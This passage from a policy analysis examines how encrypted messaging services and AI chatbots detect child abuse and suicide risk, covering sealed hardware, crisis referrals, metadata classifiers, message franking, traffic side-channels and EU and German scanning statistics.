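This protection is weaker than end-to-end encryption between two phones because it depends on hardware in the company's building. The security firm Trail of Bits audited Meta's system before launch and found 28 problems, including eight serious ones, which Meta fixed. The firm writes in *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) that any input the hardware fails to check can become a weakness. The ACLU, an American civil liberties group, warns that if someone forced Meta to extract a secret key from one of these servers, another computer could use the key to pose as sealed hardware and read what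 phones sent.

The chatbot can still detect a crisis because the model has to process the message to answer it. It can change its reply and give a helpline number without sending Meta any information. Automated moderation continues inside the sealed area, and Meta's staff can see a message only if the user reports it.

The sealed system keeps no record of a conversation after the user leaves, so it cannot connect warning signs from different days. It also cannot offer alerts like OpenAI's, which require a person to read the chat first. In principle it could send a fixed message to a contact the user had named, but at a precision of 15 per cent it would send more than five false alerts for every correct one, with nobody checking them first. Asking the user before sending would prevent most of the false alerts, but no alert would be sent if a user at risk refused.

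Sealed hardware has one advantage over a scanner with a secret list. If Meta added a rule for reporting suicidal users, the software would no longer match the logged version, and phones would not connect until Meta published the change. This works only if the log covers everything that can alter the system's behaviour.

### Helplines, replies, contacts and police

Chatbots reliably offer helplines when someone is explicit about suicidal thoughts. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) began its test conversations with 15 statements, ranging from a passive wish to be dead to an immediate intention to die. In every conversation, the chatbot referred the user to help after at most five such statements. ChatGPT's teen mode missed more than one in four of the referrals that psychiatrists thought necessary in Common Sense Media's tests, which also covered other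 mental health conditions. Another Common Sense Media assessment (2026) found that Claude offered crisis resources and kept to them when testers pushed back.

Anthropic also deliberately shows its helpline banner to people writing fiction about suicide and to people worried about someone else. The tests of referrals measured whether help appeared on the screen, but none tracked whether real users called or were safer afterwards.

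The evidence from hospitals is better. Spittal and colleagues list several kinds of care that reduce repeated self-harm and need no risk score, including talking therapy, brief follow-up contact and safety planning. In safety planning, a patient works out in advance how to get through a crisis. Anthropic's *Crisis helpline support in Claude* describes a digital safety plan that users can make themselves. The hospital results make this reasonable to offer, but they do not show that a plan made alone on a screen works as well.

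A better chatbot reply reaches the user immediately, and nobody else has to know. Clinicians working with OpenAI compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o on 630 difficult replies about self-harm and suicide and found that GPT-5 gave 52 per cent fewer undesirable answers. Across the mental health topics they reviewed, the clinicians agreed only 71 to 77 per cent of the time, so there is no settled standard for a good reply. A better reply also doesn't prove that the user benefited. One of the Ash users who received no helpline number wrote afterwards that the urge to self-harm had gone away, which is encouraging but only one person's account.

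Unlike a chatbot, a trusted contact can visit the person in crisis. The psychologist Ursula Whiteside told NPR that people in peer support groups for suicidal thoughts wanted a way to choose a contact while they were thinking clearly. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic, was less sure about people who have never told anyone about such thoughts, because those seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden to others. If only one user in ten names a contact, and people at risk are no more likely than others to do so, alerts can cover at most a tenth of those in crisis. OpenAI told NPR that adoption was good but gave no numbers. When an NPR producer set up a new account, ChatGPT did not mention the feature, and when she asked about it, it at first suggested she was thinking of another app.

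Alerting parents is riskier because the teenager may not have chosen them as contacts. One of Common Sense Media's fictional teenagers lives with an abusive father and tells ChatGPT that he would react violently if contacted. Alerting the father could harm a child in that position, even if the risk was flagged correctly. It would be safer to alert another adult or give the child a helpline to call.

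The best argument for sending the police is that they can reach someone who is in immediate danger and has named no contact. But officers may frighten a person in crisis, and at the error rates calculated earlier, most visits would be to people who were never in danger. Sending the police is easier to defend for someone who has described a plan and a time than for everyone a classifier flags.

All of these comparisons assume that people will keep confiding. In NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), the family of Sophie Rottenberg, who died by suicide at 29, say she hid her suicidal thoughts from her therapist, parents and best friend but told ChatGPT about them. Supporters of alerts can argue that a message to her family might have saved her, and opponents that she might have told the chatbot nothing if she had expected such a message, but one case can't settle the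 question.

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the answer. Suppose the chatbot's own response does one unit of good for each person who confides, and an alert adds *a* units for each person in crisis whom the software flags. If recall is *r*, and alerts lead a share *d* of people to stop confiding, alerts do more good than they prevent when

$$d < \frac{ra}{1+ra}$$

If an alert does as much good as the chatbot's response and recall is 50 per cent, alerts are worthwhile as long as fewer than a third of people fall silent. If recall is 10 per cent, the limit is about 9 per cent. False alarms would lower both limits. A service could estimate *d*, the share who fall silent, by explaining its alerts prominently to a random half of new users and comparing how many in each half later mention suicide.

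## What providers find through metadata and user reports

A service that cannot read messages still has information about the accounts that send them, and its users can show it messages that worry them. According to WhatsApp's *Stopping Abuse* (2019), the company focuses on account behavior and user reports because messages are end-to-end encrypted. Neither method requires software on the phone to inspect what people write.

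### The signals that stay readable

A messaging provider can usually see when each user joined, how many messages an account sends, how many go to people who have never written back, and how many recipients block it. It can also see how large a group is and how quickly members join and leave. WhatsApp can see group names, descriptions and pictures, as well as users' profile photos. It scans the profile photos for child abuse images, so ordinary image matching still works on that small part of the service.

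Some warning signs depend on records that an app may not keep. Signal keeps almost no such records. WhatsApp does not keep a general log of who messages whom, so to spot an account that writes to many strangers, it would have to count the account's new contacts as messages pass through.

Pfefferkorn (2022), in *Content-Oblivious Trust and Safety Techniques*, surveyed 13 people from 11 companies and organisations about how they detect abuse on services including WhatsApp, Facebook Messenger and Instagram's messaging. Nine said they used metadata, and all nine looked at IP addresses, account names and how often an account acted. Eight used the account's age and earlier reports about it. Only five used the social graph (who is connected to whom) and only two estimated users' ages, although a service needs both to find adults approaching children.

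File and folder names can also help identify collectors, because some label their files with the terms they search for. A classifier could score those names without opening a picture, which would help a cloud storage company or police with a seized drive. It would be little help to an encrypted messaging service, since apps normally encrypt a file's name along with the file.

### An adult who writes to many children

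Suppose a service has a million accounts. A hundred belong to adults looking for children to abuse, and 1,000 belong to spammers. The table gives invented figures for how many accounts of each kind show four warning signs.

| Sign | Offenders | Spammers | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| The account is less than a week old | 50% | 80% | 1% |
| It wrote to 20 or more apparent children this week | 60% | 20% | 0.1% |
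| Those children have no contacts in common | 90% | 90% | 10% |
| Most of them ignored or blocked it | 80% | 90% | 5% |

A simple classifier treats the signs as independent and multiplies the percentages, much as naive Bayes does with the messages in a conversation. About 22 per cent of offenders, 13 per cent of spammers and 1 in 20 million other users would show all four signs. The service would flag 22 offenders, 130 spammers and almost certainly no ordinary users.

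The last result is too optimistic, because the signs tend to occur together. A 15-year-old who has a new phone number, gave a false age and is looking for people to play a game with could easily show all four. A new football coach would probably not be flagged, since the children on a team know one another. If 50 ordinary users in the million show all four signs, about 11 per cent of the flagged accounts belong to offenders.

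Whether 11 per cent is good enough depends on what the service does with the accounts. If it only closes them, closing a spammer's account is also justified, so three closures in four are justified. If it reports them to the police as suspected groomers, nearly nine reports in ten are wrong. This result is consistent with Levy and Robinson's doubt that metadata is much use for anything beyond closing accounts.

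More advanced classifiers learn from past cases how the signs combine. They might learn, for example, that spammers send everyone the same number of messages while a groomer writes more and more to the few children who answer. WhatsApp trained its system partly on accounts it had already dealt with, according to its engineer Matt Jones in 9to5Mac's *WhatsApp bans 2M accounts per month, explains the automated tools used* (2019). A system trained this way is best at finding accounts that resemble those already caught. An offender who writes to two children a month from a three-year-old account shows none of the signs in the table.

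### Millions of bans

In early 2019 WhatsApp was banning about two million accounts a month for all kinds of abuse. It identified three-quarters of problem accounts without a user's report or any human involvement, and 20 per cent of them as they registered. Around the same time, The Quint reported that WhatsApp was banning about 250,000 accounts a month on suspicion of sharing child abuse material, which would be roughly an eighth of all its bans.

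Meta's *Our Work to Fight Child Exploitation on Our Apps* (2026) gives more recent figures, but none specifically for WhatsApp, which Meta owns. It reports that in 2025 Meta automatically removed more than 4 million Facebook and Instagram accounts for suspicious activity related to children. Meta also removed 36 million pieces of content for child exploitation. It published these numbers while defending itself against news reports about Instagram ads in India that broke its rules on child exploitation.

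Four million accounts is about one for every 875 of Meta's 3.5 billion users. The number could be this large because Meta is catching many offenders, because the same people keep opening new accounts, or because it is removing many innocent users. Meta doesn't report its error rate or how many appeals succeed, so there is no way to tell which explanation is right. It also doesn't report how many removals led to a police investigation or to help for a child.

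Of the child sexual exploitation content that Meta removed between October and December 2025, the company found more than 96 per cent before anyone reported it. This figure leaves out everything that neither Meta nor its users noticed. It is also weak evidence about encrypted services, because Meta can read posts on Facebook and Instagram.

Technology companies also share signals about accounts and behaviour that they consider predatory through Lantern, a programme that Meta helped to found. By the end of 2025 they had shared more than 2 million signals, which supported over 350,000 enforcement actions. The provider of an encrypted app could learn this way that one of its users had approached children on a service where the messages were readable. But a company can also pass on a mistaken suspicion about someone to other companies.

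### Judging a group by its name

Illegal groups that want new members have to make themselves recognisable, which can also make them easier to detect. In the late 2010s, charities found WhatsApp groups with up to 256 members that were sharing child abuse material under explicit pictures or names, including the abbreviation "cp" for child pornography. NDTV, citing a *Financial Times* investigation, reported that WhatsApp's automated systems had missed many of them. Missing such obvious signs was a serious failure of recall. Several groups were still active weeks after the charities had told Facebook about them.

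British regulation now gives these signs more weight. Ofcom, the online safety regulator, says it has no power over people's devices, but on 16 November 2026 it published new measures for online services. Ofcom's *Online Safety* (2026) recommends that services ban users who generate, share or upload child sexual exploitation and abuse content. Revised guidance published the same day covers encrypted chats. *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules* (Martin, 2026) reports that this guidance allows a platform to judge a whole group by its profile picture, its description, or coded terms backed by a British police report.

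A platform normally decides whether a picture or message is illegal by looking at it. Even before Ofcom revised its guidance, it described the bar for child abuse images as relatively low. The main question was whether there were reasonable grounds to infer that the person in the image was under 18. A company that cannot open the images in an encrypted group cannot answer that question, but under the new guidance it can draw a conclusion about the group from what is visible outside the encryption.

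Coded terms are the riskiest evidence because they are short and often have innocent meanings. "CP" also stands for cerebral palsy, and parents of children with the condition might well call their group "CP kids". The police report is a sensible safeguard if it explains how offenders use a term, but a platform would still have to consider the rest of the group's name and its description.

Banning every member of a group can be unfair to some of them, even when the platform has judged the group correctly. Someone may have joined through a misleading link or not have opened the group for months. The new ban is for people who generate, share or upload abuse material, and encryption prevents the platform from seeing which members did. Martin describes exceptions for victims and possibly for people who promptly report images they did not want, since an abuser could send illegal pictures to harass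 someone. Platforms that banned whole groups would need similar exceptions.

Offenders can also give a group an innocuous name such as "Holiday photos". This would make the group harder for strangers to find, which might reduce the spread of material, but it wouldn't hinder people who already know one another.

Ofcom acknowledged that enforcement of this kind "may interfere significantly with users' privacy". In earlier guidance, it warned that checking account information to work out someone's age was likely to interfere very significantly with the privacy of the user and the people they talk to.

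### What metadata reveals

A service can learn a great deal about someone without reading their messages, for example if they message a suicide helpline at three in the morning and then a sister they have not written to for a year. Records of contacts can also expose a journalist's sources or an affair. The more accurately a classifier can identify groomers from their contact records, the more it could reveal about everyone else. A new account that approaches many strangers with no contacts in common might belong to a groomer or to a union organiser. ProPublica reports that WhatsApp shares metadata with law enforcement.

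People outside the service can learn things too. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, showed that an internet provider, or anyone monitoring a café's Wi-Fi, can sometimes work out what a person is asking an AI chatbot about. These chats have ordinary encryption between the user and the company, which hides the words but not their length:

$$\text{size of encrypted data} = \text{size of text} + C$$

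Here *C* is a small constant. A chatbot sends its answer in small pieces as it writes, so an observer can record the size of each piece and the time between pieces. Answers on the same topic tend to produce similar sequences.

McDonald and Bar Or, who work at Microsoft, chose one topic, the legality of money laundering. They used a language model to write 100 versions of the question, put each version to 28 AI models 100 times, and mixed in up to 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They trained classifiers on 80 of the versions and tested them on the other 20. For 17 of the 28 models, the classifiers scored above 98 per cent on a measure that combines precision and recall across all thresholds. Google's and Amazon's models were harder to attack, perhaps because they send their answers in larger batches.

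The researchers also projected that if only about one conversation in 10,000 were on the chosen topic, precision would be 100 per cent for 17 models, with recall of 5 to 20 per cent. The test was too small to establish such high precision. A classifier that made no mistakes on the 11,716 unrelated questions could still have a false positive rate as high as 1 in 3,900. At that rate and with 20 per cent recall, it would raise about 13 false alarms for every conversation it correctly identified.

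A government searching for dissidents might accept those odds, especially if it could watch the same people for weeks. McDonald and Bar Or did not test questions about suicide, but a similar classifier might identify people in crisis without the chatbot company's help. Sealed hardware like that behind Meta's Incognito Chat doesn't prevent this by itself, because the answer still has to travel to the user's phone. The researchers tried adding random padding, sending words in batches and inserting extra packets. Each defence made the attack less effective, but none stopped it completely. Some providers have since introduced countermeasures.

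Metadata analysis by the service itself does badly on several of the five questions about surveillance. The service searches every account, whether or not it suspects the user. Little extra data has to leave the phone, although the service may keep records it would otherwise delete. The service learns the result and can pass it to the police or other companies. Users can't see the check or turn it off, and the service can change what it looks for on its own servers without anyone outside knowing.

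Apple's abandoned photo search did better on the last two points, since users could have opted out and checked that everyone had the same list. But metadata analysis has the advantage of keeping messages secret. Someone may lose their account over a false alarm, but no reviewer sees their private pictures as a result.

### Proving what someone sent

A user report gives the company readable messages from the reporter's own phone. The company carried those messages only in encrypted form, so it has no readable copy to check them against. An angry former partner could make up a threat and report it. Message franking, which Facebook introduced first, prevents this. *Transcript Franking for Encrypted Messaging* (Namavari and Ristenpart, 2025) describes the usual method, which has four steps.

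1. The sender's phone turns the message *m* into a commitment *c*, which works like a sealed envelope. It reveals nothing about the message, but nobody can later change what is inside. A key *k* opens it.
2. The phone encrypts *m* and *k* for the recipient, and attaches *c* where the server can see it.
3. The server stamps the commitment with a code *t* that only it can produce, using its secret key *K*, and passes everything on:

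$$t = \mathrm{MAC}_K(\text{sender}, c)$$

4. The recipient's phone decrypts *m* and *k*, and rejects the message if they do not fit *c*.

To report the message, the recipient sends the company *m*, *k*, *c* and *t*. The company checks its stamp and confirms that the key opens the commitment to that message. The recipient cannot invent a message, because it would not fit the stamped commitment. The sender cannot send a message that looks normal but fails the company's check, because the recipient's phone would reject it. Facebook's first version had a flaw that let senders get around the phone's check.

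The company learns nothing about messages that nobody reports. But checking the stamp requires a secret key that only the company has, so the police have to trust the company's word that a message is genuine.

A report of genuine messages can still mislead if it leaves some out. Suppose a girl asks her uncle whether he wants to see her new puppy, and he answers, "Yes, send me a picture." Anyone who reported only his answer could make him look like a groomer. Timestamps don't fully solve the problem, because they don't prove that he had received her question before he wrote his reply.

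Namavari and Ristenpart designed transcript franking to show the order of messages and any gaps between them. The server keeps four counters for a conversation between two people: the number of messages each has sent and received. Whenever a phone sends or receives a message, the server issues a stamped record of the current counts. The record for the uncle's answer would show one message sent and one received. A moderator who saw only that answer would know that the report left out a message the uncle had already received. If the uncle had written before the question arrived, the record would show that he had received nothing.

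Transcript franking also lets people report messages that they sent themselves. Earlier schemes of this kind did not, because the server couldn't be sure that the reporter had sent a valid message. In transcript franking, the recipient's phone confirms that it received a valid message. A child could therefore report both sides of a conversation and choose which parts to show. This is valuable in grooming cases, because the five messages that WhatsApp forwards with a report may not show how an adult won a child's trust.

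A moderator can see that messages are missing but not what they contained, so the reporter can still mislead the moderator somewhat. The scheme also creates a little more metadata, since the server must count the messages each person sends and receives. Namavari and Ristenpart describe a version in which the phones store the counts instead.

User reports raise fewer surveillance concerns because a participant decides what to reveal. The sender has no such choice and may not expect a stranger to read the message. ProPublica obtained a whistleblower complaint describing how WhatsApp used outside contractors and artificial intelligence to examine messages, images and videos. The complaint alleged that the company's privacy claims were false. WhatsApp said it had not seen the complaint. Whether or not the complaint is accurate, users need to know that people working for the company may read what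 a recipient reports.

### Who reports, and who stays silent

Pfefferkorn asked all 13 respondents which method was most useful for detecting each kind of abuse. The table shows their answers for the harms closest to those considered here. The columns do not add up to 13 because some people gave no answer or said the question did not apply.

| Most useful method | Child abuse images | Grooming and other child exploitation | Self-harm |
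|---|---|---|---|
| Automated scanning of content | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Metadata | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| User reports | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Don't know | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Eight of the nine providers that used metadata used it against child abuse images, but nobody considered it the best tool for detecting them. Pfefferkorn concludes that end-to-end encryption would probably harm detection of these images the most, and detection of most other abuse much less. Supporters of encryption can argue from this that services have good ways to fight most abuse without reading messages, while opponents can reply that child abuse images, the exception, are among the most serious kinds of abuse.

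The survey offers limited evidence. Three of its 13 respondents ran or represented sites with between 2,000 and 24,000 active users, and their answers counted as much as WhatsApp's. Without them, only one respondent preferred user reports for grooming, while three preferred scanning and two preferred metadata. The survey also dates from 2021. It did not define "most useful", so respondents could have meant the method that found the most cases or the one that made the fewest mistakes.

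Six respondents preferred user reports for self-harm, perhaps because a friend who notices that something is wrong can report it. Yet only seven of the 12 providers with in-app abuse reporting had an option for self-harm. Eight had options for child abuse images and for grooming, and 11 had one for spam.

Missing or confusing options are one reason children do not report. Pfefferkorn cites a 2021 survey by Thorn in which most of the children were confident that they knew how to use reporting tools, but fewer than half had used them to report a potentially harmful encounter. For certain sexual approaches, many felt that none of the usual menu options fitted what had happened, and most wanted to know more about what happens after a report.

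Better menus would help these children, but they would do less for a child who trusts the adult or fears blackmail. When Ofcom published its children's codes, Rachel de Souza, the Children's Commissioner for England, objected that "children should not be expected to police the online world themselves", as Morning Star reported. A service that relies on reports does expect this of them, but it can at least make reporting less frightening by promising not to punish children for pictures that someone pressured them to send.

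More reports can also mean more mistaken or malicious ones. When Twitter let people in three countries report misinformation, only about 10 per cent of the reports were actionable. Franking would not have helped, because the posts were real and the problem was users' judgment. Users could also misjudge messages when reporting grooming. If a service counts earlier reports as a warning sign, a group of hostile users could get someone banned by reporting harmless messages.

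Many people who receive abuse images never asked for them. Pfefferkorn mentions a small study by Facebook staff in which people who shared such images without malicious intent, for example out of outrage, outnumbered malicious sharers three to one. Some of their recipients might report the images if the app made it easy.

Offenders who trade images willingly have no reason to report each other, so reporting depends on someone else being in the conversation. If 1 per cent of the members of abuse groups were there by mistake or had second thoughts, and half of those people would file a report, a group of 200 would have about a 63 per cent chance of producing at least one report. The chance would fall to about 5 per cent in a group of ten, and to zero in a conversation between two offenders who trust each other.

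Metadata is weakest in the same cases as user reports, because a small, stable group with an unremarkable name and no interest in recruiting gives a classifier little to detect. The most private circles of offenders can therefore escape both methods unless the police infiltrate them or seize a member's phone. This is a good argument for client-side scanning, which runs on the phone and doesn't depend on a participant reporting the conversation, though offenders this careful may also avoid the scan.

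## What the records of scanning readable messages show

Apple never turned its scanner on, so there is no record from it of how client-side scanning works on real offenders. The closest evidence comes from services that can read their users' messages and have scanned them for years. Unlike any laboratory test, these services search the ordinary messages of millions of people, where abuse material occurs at its true, low rate, and police have to deal with their reports.

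A scanner on the phone would probably use the same lists of known images and send reports to the same police forces, but it would lack the advantages of a server described earlier. When a server flags a message, an employee can read the rest of the conversation before anyone calls the police. An encrypted service could do this only if the phone sent it the conversation. The users differ as well, since the most careful offenders may avoid any service that openly scans.

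If offenders have moved to encrypted services, abuse material is more common there, and a larger share of flags might be right than when scanning readable messages.

The fullest records come from the European Union, where a temporary exception to the privacy rules let companies scan messages for child abuse if they published yearly figures. Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and the social app Yubo published figures for 2023 and 2024, which the European Commission collected in its November 2025 report.

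### What each company counts as an error

The companies measured their errors in different ways.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | What the rate measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1.14% | 0.54% | Share of hash matches that human reviewers rejected |
| Meta | 0.32% | 0.12% | Share of removed items that Meta restored after an appeal |
| Yubo | 20% | 13% | Share of automatic flags for grooming or new abuse images on which moderators took no action |
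| LinkedIn | 0% | 0% | Share of appeals that succeeded (there was one appeal in two years) |
| Microsoft | None | None | Too little data, according to Microsoft |

None of these figures is a false positive rate as defined earlier, which is the share of all harmless scanned items that a service wrongly flags. Google's and Yubo's rates are the share of flags that reviewers reject, so a rate of 0.54 per cent means a precision of 99.46 per cent. None of the companies published its recall.

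The best evidence that image matching works comes from Google, whose software flagged 1,834 items in EU messages and email in 2024. Reviewers rejected ten of them. Because that count is so small, the true error rate could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 1 per cent, which is still low. These numbers cover only hash matching, not Google's classifier for new images.

The error rate can also be higher per person than per image. In 2024, Google reported 503 EU accounts for sending abuse material, received 216 appeals against suspensions and reinstated 19 accounts. If all 19 were among the 503, Google reversed nearly 4 per cent of its suspensions, about seven times its error rate for images. But some of the 19 may have been suspended in 2023, and some may have been hijacked, in which case the software had identified the image correctly.

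Meta's 0.12 per cent includes only mistakes that a user appealed and Meta admitted. Users appealed against the removal of about 76,900 of the 1.5 million items, or 5 per cent, and Meta restored about 1,800 of those, or 2.3 per cent. If Meta was wrong equally often about the items nobody appealed, it made about 35,000 mistakes in total. The real number is probably lower, since innocent people have more reason to appeal. But some of them will have been too ashamed to contest such an accusation, or won't have cared enough about an old account.

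Yubo provides the only figures for grooming and new images on a working service. Its precision of 87 per cent is far higher than expected from the earlier arithmetic for a classifier searching ordinary messages. Yubo's users are mostly young people seeking new friends, so grooming may be much more common there than on a general messaging app. Yubo can also set a strict threshold, and nobody knows how many groomers it misses as a result.

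Even this precision depends on people reading private messages. If all 4,484 EU cases that Yubo identified in 2024 began with an automatic flag, its moderators must also have reviewed about 670 harmless cases. An encrypted service would have to copy the messages in those 670 cases from its users' phones to find out that they were harmless, or else act on the flags without checking them.

Yubo's figures also show that matching images against a list of known abuse material would find few offending accounts on some services. In 2023 Yubo suspended 7,720 EU accounts: 6,780 for soliciting or sexually exploiting a child, 938 for sharing new abuse material, and two for sharing known material. Apple's design looked only for known material, so even without its threshold of 30 matches, it could have found only those two accounts.

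### Why half of Germany's reports were not about crimes

All five companies send their reports to NCMEC, which forwards those about Germany to the federal criminal police, the Bundeskriminalamt (BKA). The BKA received 205,728 of these reports in 2024 and judged 106,353, or 52 per cent, relevant under German criminal law, according to *Sexueller Missbrauch von Kindern* (Bundesministerium des Innern, 2025), an interior ministry press release. In 2023, 89,336 reports were relevant, just under 50 per cent, according to a government answer published by the German parliament (Deutscher Bundestag, 2025).

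Critics of scanning often treat the other half as false alarms. Meister (2026) calls them false reports in *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch*. Google's figure of half a per cent is far lower, but it measures something different. Google's reviewers decide whether a picture is child abuse material by the company's standards, while the BKA decides whether a report describes a crime in Germany.

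German law allows two 17-year-olds to film themselves having sex if both agree and they keep the film for their own use. American law treats any such film as child sexual abuse material, so an American company that finds it has to report it. The software has made no mistake, but the BKA has no crime to investigate. Sweden also told the Commission that some reports describe conduct that is legal there. Other reports may contain too little evidence to prove a crime, for example only a single sexual message to someone whose age is unknown.

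Some of the 99,375 irrelevant reports must be mistakes by the software or the reviewers. The German figures do not show how many, but error rates from elsewhere allow a rough estimate. At Google's rate, about 1,100 of the 205,728 reports would be wrong. Of the Irish referrals described earlier, 11 per cent were not child abuse material. At that rate, about 23,000 of the German reports would be wrong, less than a quarter of the irrelevant ones.

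The German figure is weak evidence that the software misidentifies pictures, but much stronger evidence about surveillance. Companies sent the BKA nearly 100,000 reports in one year about people who, as far as it could tell, had committed no crime. For the couple in the example, the report would be an intrusion even though the match was technically correct. Donata Vogtschmidt, a member of parliament for the Left party, told Meister that such reports intrude on the intimate lives of minors, whom the scanning is supposed to protect.

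The 106,353 relevant reports also involve far fewer offenders than that. According to heise's *Sexual abuse*, the BKA passed about 16,000 cases from these reports to the German states. One likely reason is that many reports concern the same person. Swedish police, for example, combine several reports about one user into a single case.

Children and teenagers make up 40 per cent of those suspected of offences involving child or youth pornography, according to heise. The interior ministry says that many of them filmed themselves or forwarded a picture without thinking. Under a law that Germany tightened in 2021 and relaxed in 2024, even a person who forwarded a picture from a chat to a teacher could be guilty of a serious crime. Such changes in the law may alter whether a report about that person counts as "relevant", even if the scanner stays the same.

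The BKA's president, Holger Münch, said that 75 per cent of leads currently allow police to identify a suspect. He expected this to rise to 95 per cent if internet providers had to record who was using each IP address and keep those records for three months. This would help police identify more suspects from existing reports without scanning more messages, but it would require records on every internet user in the country.

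### Reports about innocent people

In February 2021 a father in San Francisco photographed his toddler's swollen genitals because a nurse had asked for pictures before a video appointment. His phone copied the photos to Google's cloud storage, where a classifier flagged them as possible new abuse material. Google closed his account and reported him. The *New York Times*, which told his story in August 2022, also found that Google had closed the account of a Houston father and reported him after he photographed his son for a doctor. Police investigated both men and cleared them, but Google refused to restore their accounts. The San Francisco father lost his email, his phone service and photos of his son's first years.

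Google found these pictures in stored files, but a classifier in an encrypted messaging app would have the same problem, because parents also send such pictures to each other and to doctors. Human review did not clear the fathers. A reviewer can see that a photo shows a child's genitals, but may be unable to tell that a nurse asked for it. If Google measured its classifier's errors the way it measures those of its hash matching, it would count neither case as an error, because its reviewers did not reject the flags.

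Company error rates also leave out harm like that from the hijacked accounts in North Rhine-Westphalia, mentioned earlier, because the software had identified the material correctly. Prosecutors declined to open roughly 2,300 investigations in 2024, equal to about a seventh of the cases the BKA passed to all 16 states that year, although the two counts may not cover the same reports. Prosecutors had to read each file to catch the mistake.

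Police do not always check so carefully. *BKA meldet Kinderpornografie, die keine ist* (Meister, 2026) describes how the BKA accused a hosting company of distributing child pornography over two legal YouTube videos. The BKA admitted the error only after the journalist asked. The videos were public, so the mistake exposed nobody's private messages, but evidently no one had watched them before sending the accusation.

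Nobody has counted how many people scanning has harmed in these ways. The two fathers' cases are too few to estimate a rate, and both became known because the men talked to a newspaper. The companies knew of no EU user who had taken a complaint to court in 2023 or 2024, but that is weak evidence that such harm is rare, because suing a technology company over an accusation of this kind is expensive and embarrassing.

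### Children identified and offenders convicted

EU countries told the Commission that they had identified 22,473 child victims in 2024. Germany accounts for 19,344 of them, or 86 per cent. The Bundesministerium des Innern reports that German police recorded 18,085 children and 1,259 teenagers as victims of sexual abuse that year, which also adds up to 19,344. The German figure therefore includes every recorded victim, such as a girl whose teacher noticed that her stepfather was abusing her. Germany told the Commission that its statistics could not separate cases that began with a company's report.

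German police recorded 20,051 such victims in 2025, according to The Standard's *AI playing a growing role in child sexual abuse, German report warns* (2026). If Germany reports its figures in the same way again, the EU will appear to have identified more children, regardless of what scanning contributed.

Without Germany, the total for 2024 is 3,129. Several other countries also mix online and offline abuse in their figures. Malta's figure dropped from 889 children for 2023 to 18 for 2024 because the first came from a social welfare agency and the second from the police. Austria gave one of the few clear answers, reporting that it identified 25 children over three years through NCMEC reports.

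Austria's figure allows a rough estimate of how many children were identified across the EU. NCMEC counted about 55,600 reports concerning Austria in those three years, or one identified child for every 2,200 reports. Sweden identified 149 children in the same period. If all of them came from company reports, the Swedish rate was one child for every 700 reports. NCMEC counted 3.8 million reports concerning the EU, which would mean about 1,700 identified children at the Austrian rate and 5,500 at the Swedish rate.

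This makes it plausible that scanning helped to identify thousands of children in three years, as the Commission believes, but data from two small countries is not enough to prove it. The estimate also leaves out children whom police outside the EU identified from the same images. The identified children range from those rescued from years of abuse to teenagers who had sent one picture to a blackmailer.

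Convictions are no easier to trace, since only Sweden and Estonia confirmed that their figures counted only convictions resulting from NCMEC reports. Over three years, Sweden had 232 convictions, about one for every 450 reports, and Estonia had 18, about one for every 850. These rates will rise because courts had not finished with many of the later cases. They also understate what the reports achieved, since several reports can lead to one conviction and police can protect a child without a conviction.

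The BDK, a union of German detectives, says a considerable share of investigations into child pornography begin with companies' scanning. German figures are consistent with this. Police recorded about 52,500 offences involving child or youth pornography in 2024. If each of the 16,000 cases that the BKA passed on led to one recorded offence, NCMEC reports led police to about three in ten of these offences.

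But most of these cases involve possessing or sharing images. According to heise, most of the hands-on abuse known to German police happens in the child's immediate surroundings. A search for images sometimes reveals that the suspect is also abusing a child, but no German statistic shows how often. In September 2026, the opposition party AfD asked the government in a parliamentary question how many of the 106,353 relevant reports had led to investigations, searches, charges or convictions (Rupp, Jünger and colleagues, 2026, *Effiziente Strafverfolgung im digitalen Raum*).

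The police can also have more reports than they can investigate. In 2023 Sweden ran a national operation to work through NCMEC reports that officers had set aside, some of them from 2018. If one of those 2018 reports concerned an adult who was abusing a child, the abuse could have continued for five more years. More detectives might have helped that child, but more scanning would not have, because the police already had the report.

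Removing images does not depend on the police, and each removal leaves one fewer copy of a survivor's abuse for strangers to look at, even if nobody is arrested. Meta acted against 3.6 million items of abuse material connected with EU users in 2023 and 1.5 million in 2024. Removal is probably the benefit that the records establish best. They do not show what share of the material was removed, because one video forwarded a thousand times can count as a thousand items, and nobody knows how many copies were missed.

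### How much encryption reduced reports

If scanning readable messages finds abuse, reports should fall when services encrypt those messages. Reports from chat, messaging and email services in the EU fell by 59 per cent, from 831,700 in 2023 to 344,200 in 2024. NCMEC attributes this partly to services that adopted end-to-end encryption and stopped looking for abuse.

In December 2023 Meta began encrypting personal chats on Messenger by default, and the number of items it acted against in the EU fell by 58 per cent the following year. The timing is consistent with encryption having caused the fall. Over the same period, reports from social media and gaming platforms, including their built-in chats, rose by 12 per cent. A general decline in abuse, or in companies' willingness to report it, would probably have reduced those reports too.

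But reports were already falling before Messenger changed. Messaging and email produced 1,015,200 reports in 2022 and 18 per cent fewer in 2023. If the number had kept falling at that pace, there would have been about 681,000 reports in 2024, but there were half that many. Numbers can also fall because a company scans less. Microsoft scanned fewer items in 2024 and found 26,000 worldwide, down from 32,000, while the share it identified as abuse stayed the same.

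Changes in counting explain another part of the fall. In 2024 NCMEC began letting companies bundle many reports about one viral picture or video into a single report. NCMEC estimated that the 20.5 million reports it received worldwide that year represented 29.2 million separate incidents. If companies bundled messaging reports from the EU to the same extent, the 344,200 reports would represent about 490,000 incidents, and the fall from 2023 would be 41 per cent instead of 59.

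Companies might also have moved some messaging reports to other categories. Reports from social media, gaming and all other services rose by about 94,000 in total, so even if the whole increase came from relabelled messaging reports, that would explain only about a fifth of the fall. Neither change in counting explains why Meta's own tally of abuse items dropped so sharply, unless Meta also changed how it counted them.

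The table compares the number of NCMEC reports about five countries.

| Country | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 138,193 | 173,560 | 197,201 |
| France | 227,465 | 310,519 | 150,684 |
| Poland | 235,310 | 108,800 | 79,174 |
| Romania | 96,287 | 133,054 | 44,424 |
| Hungary | 109,434 | 25,643 | 16,718 |

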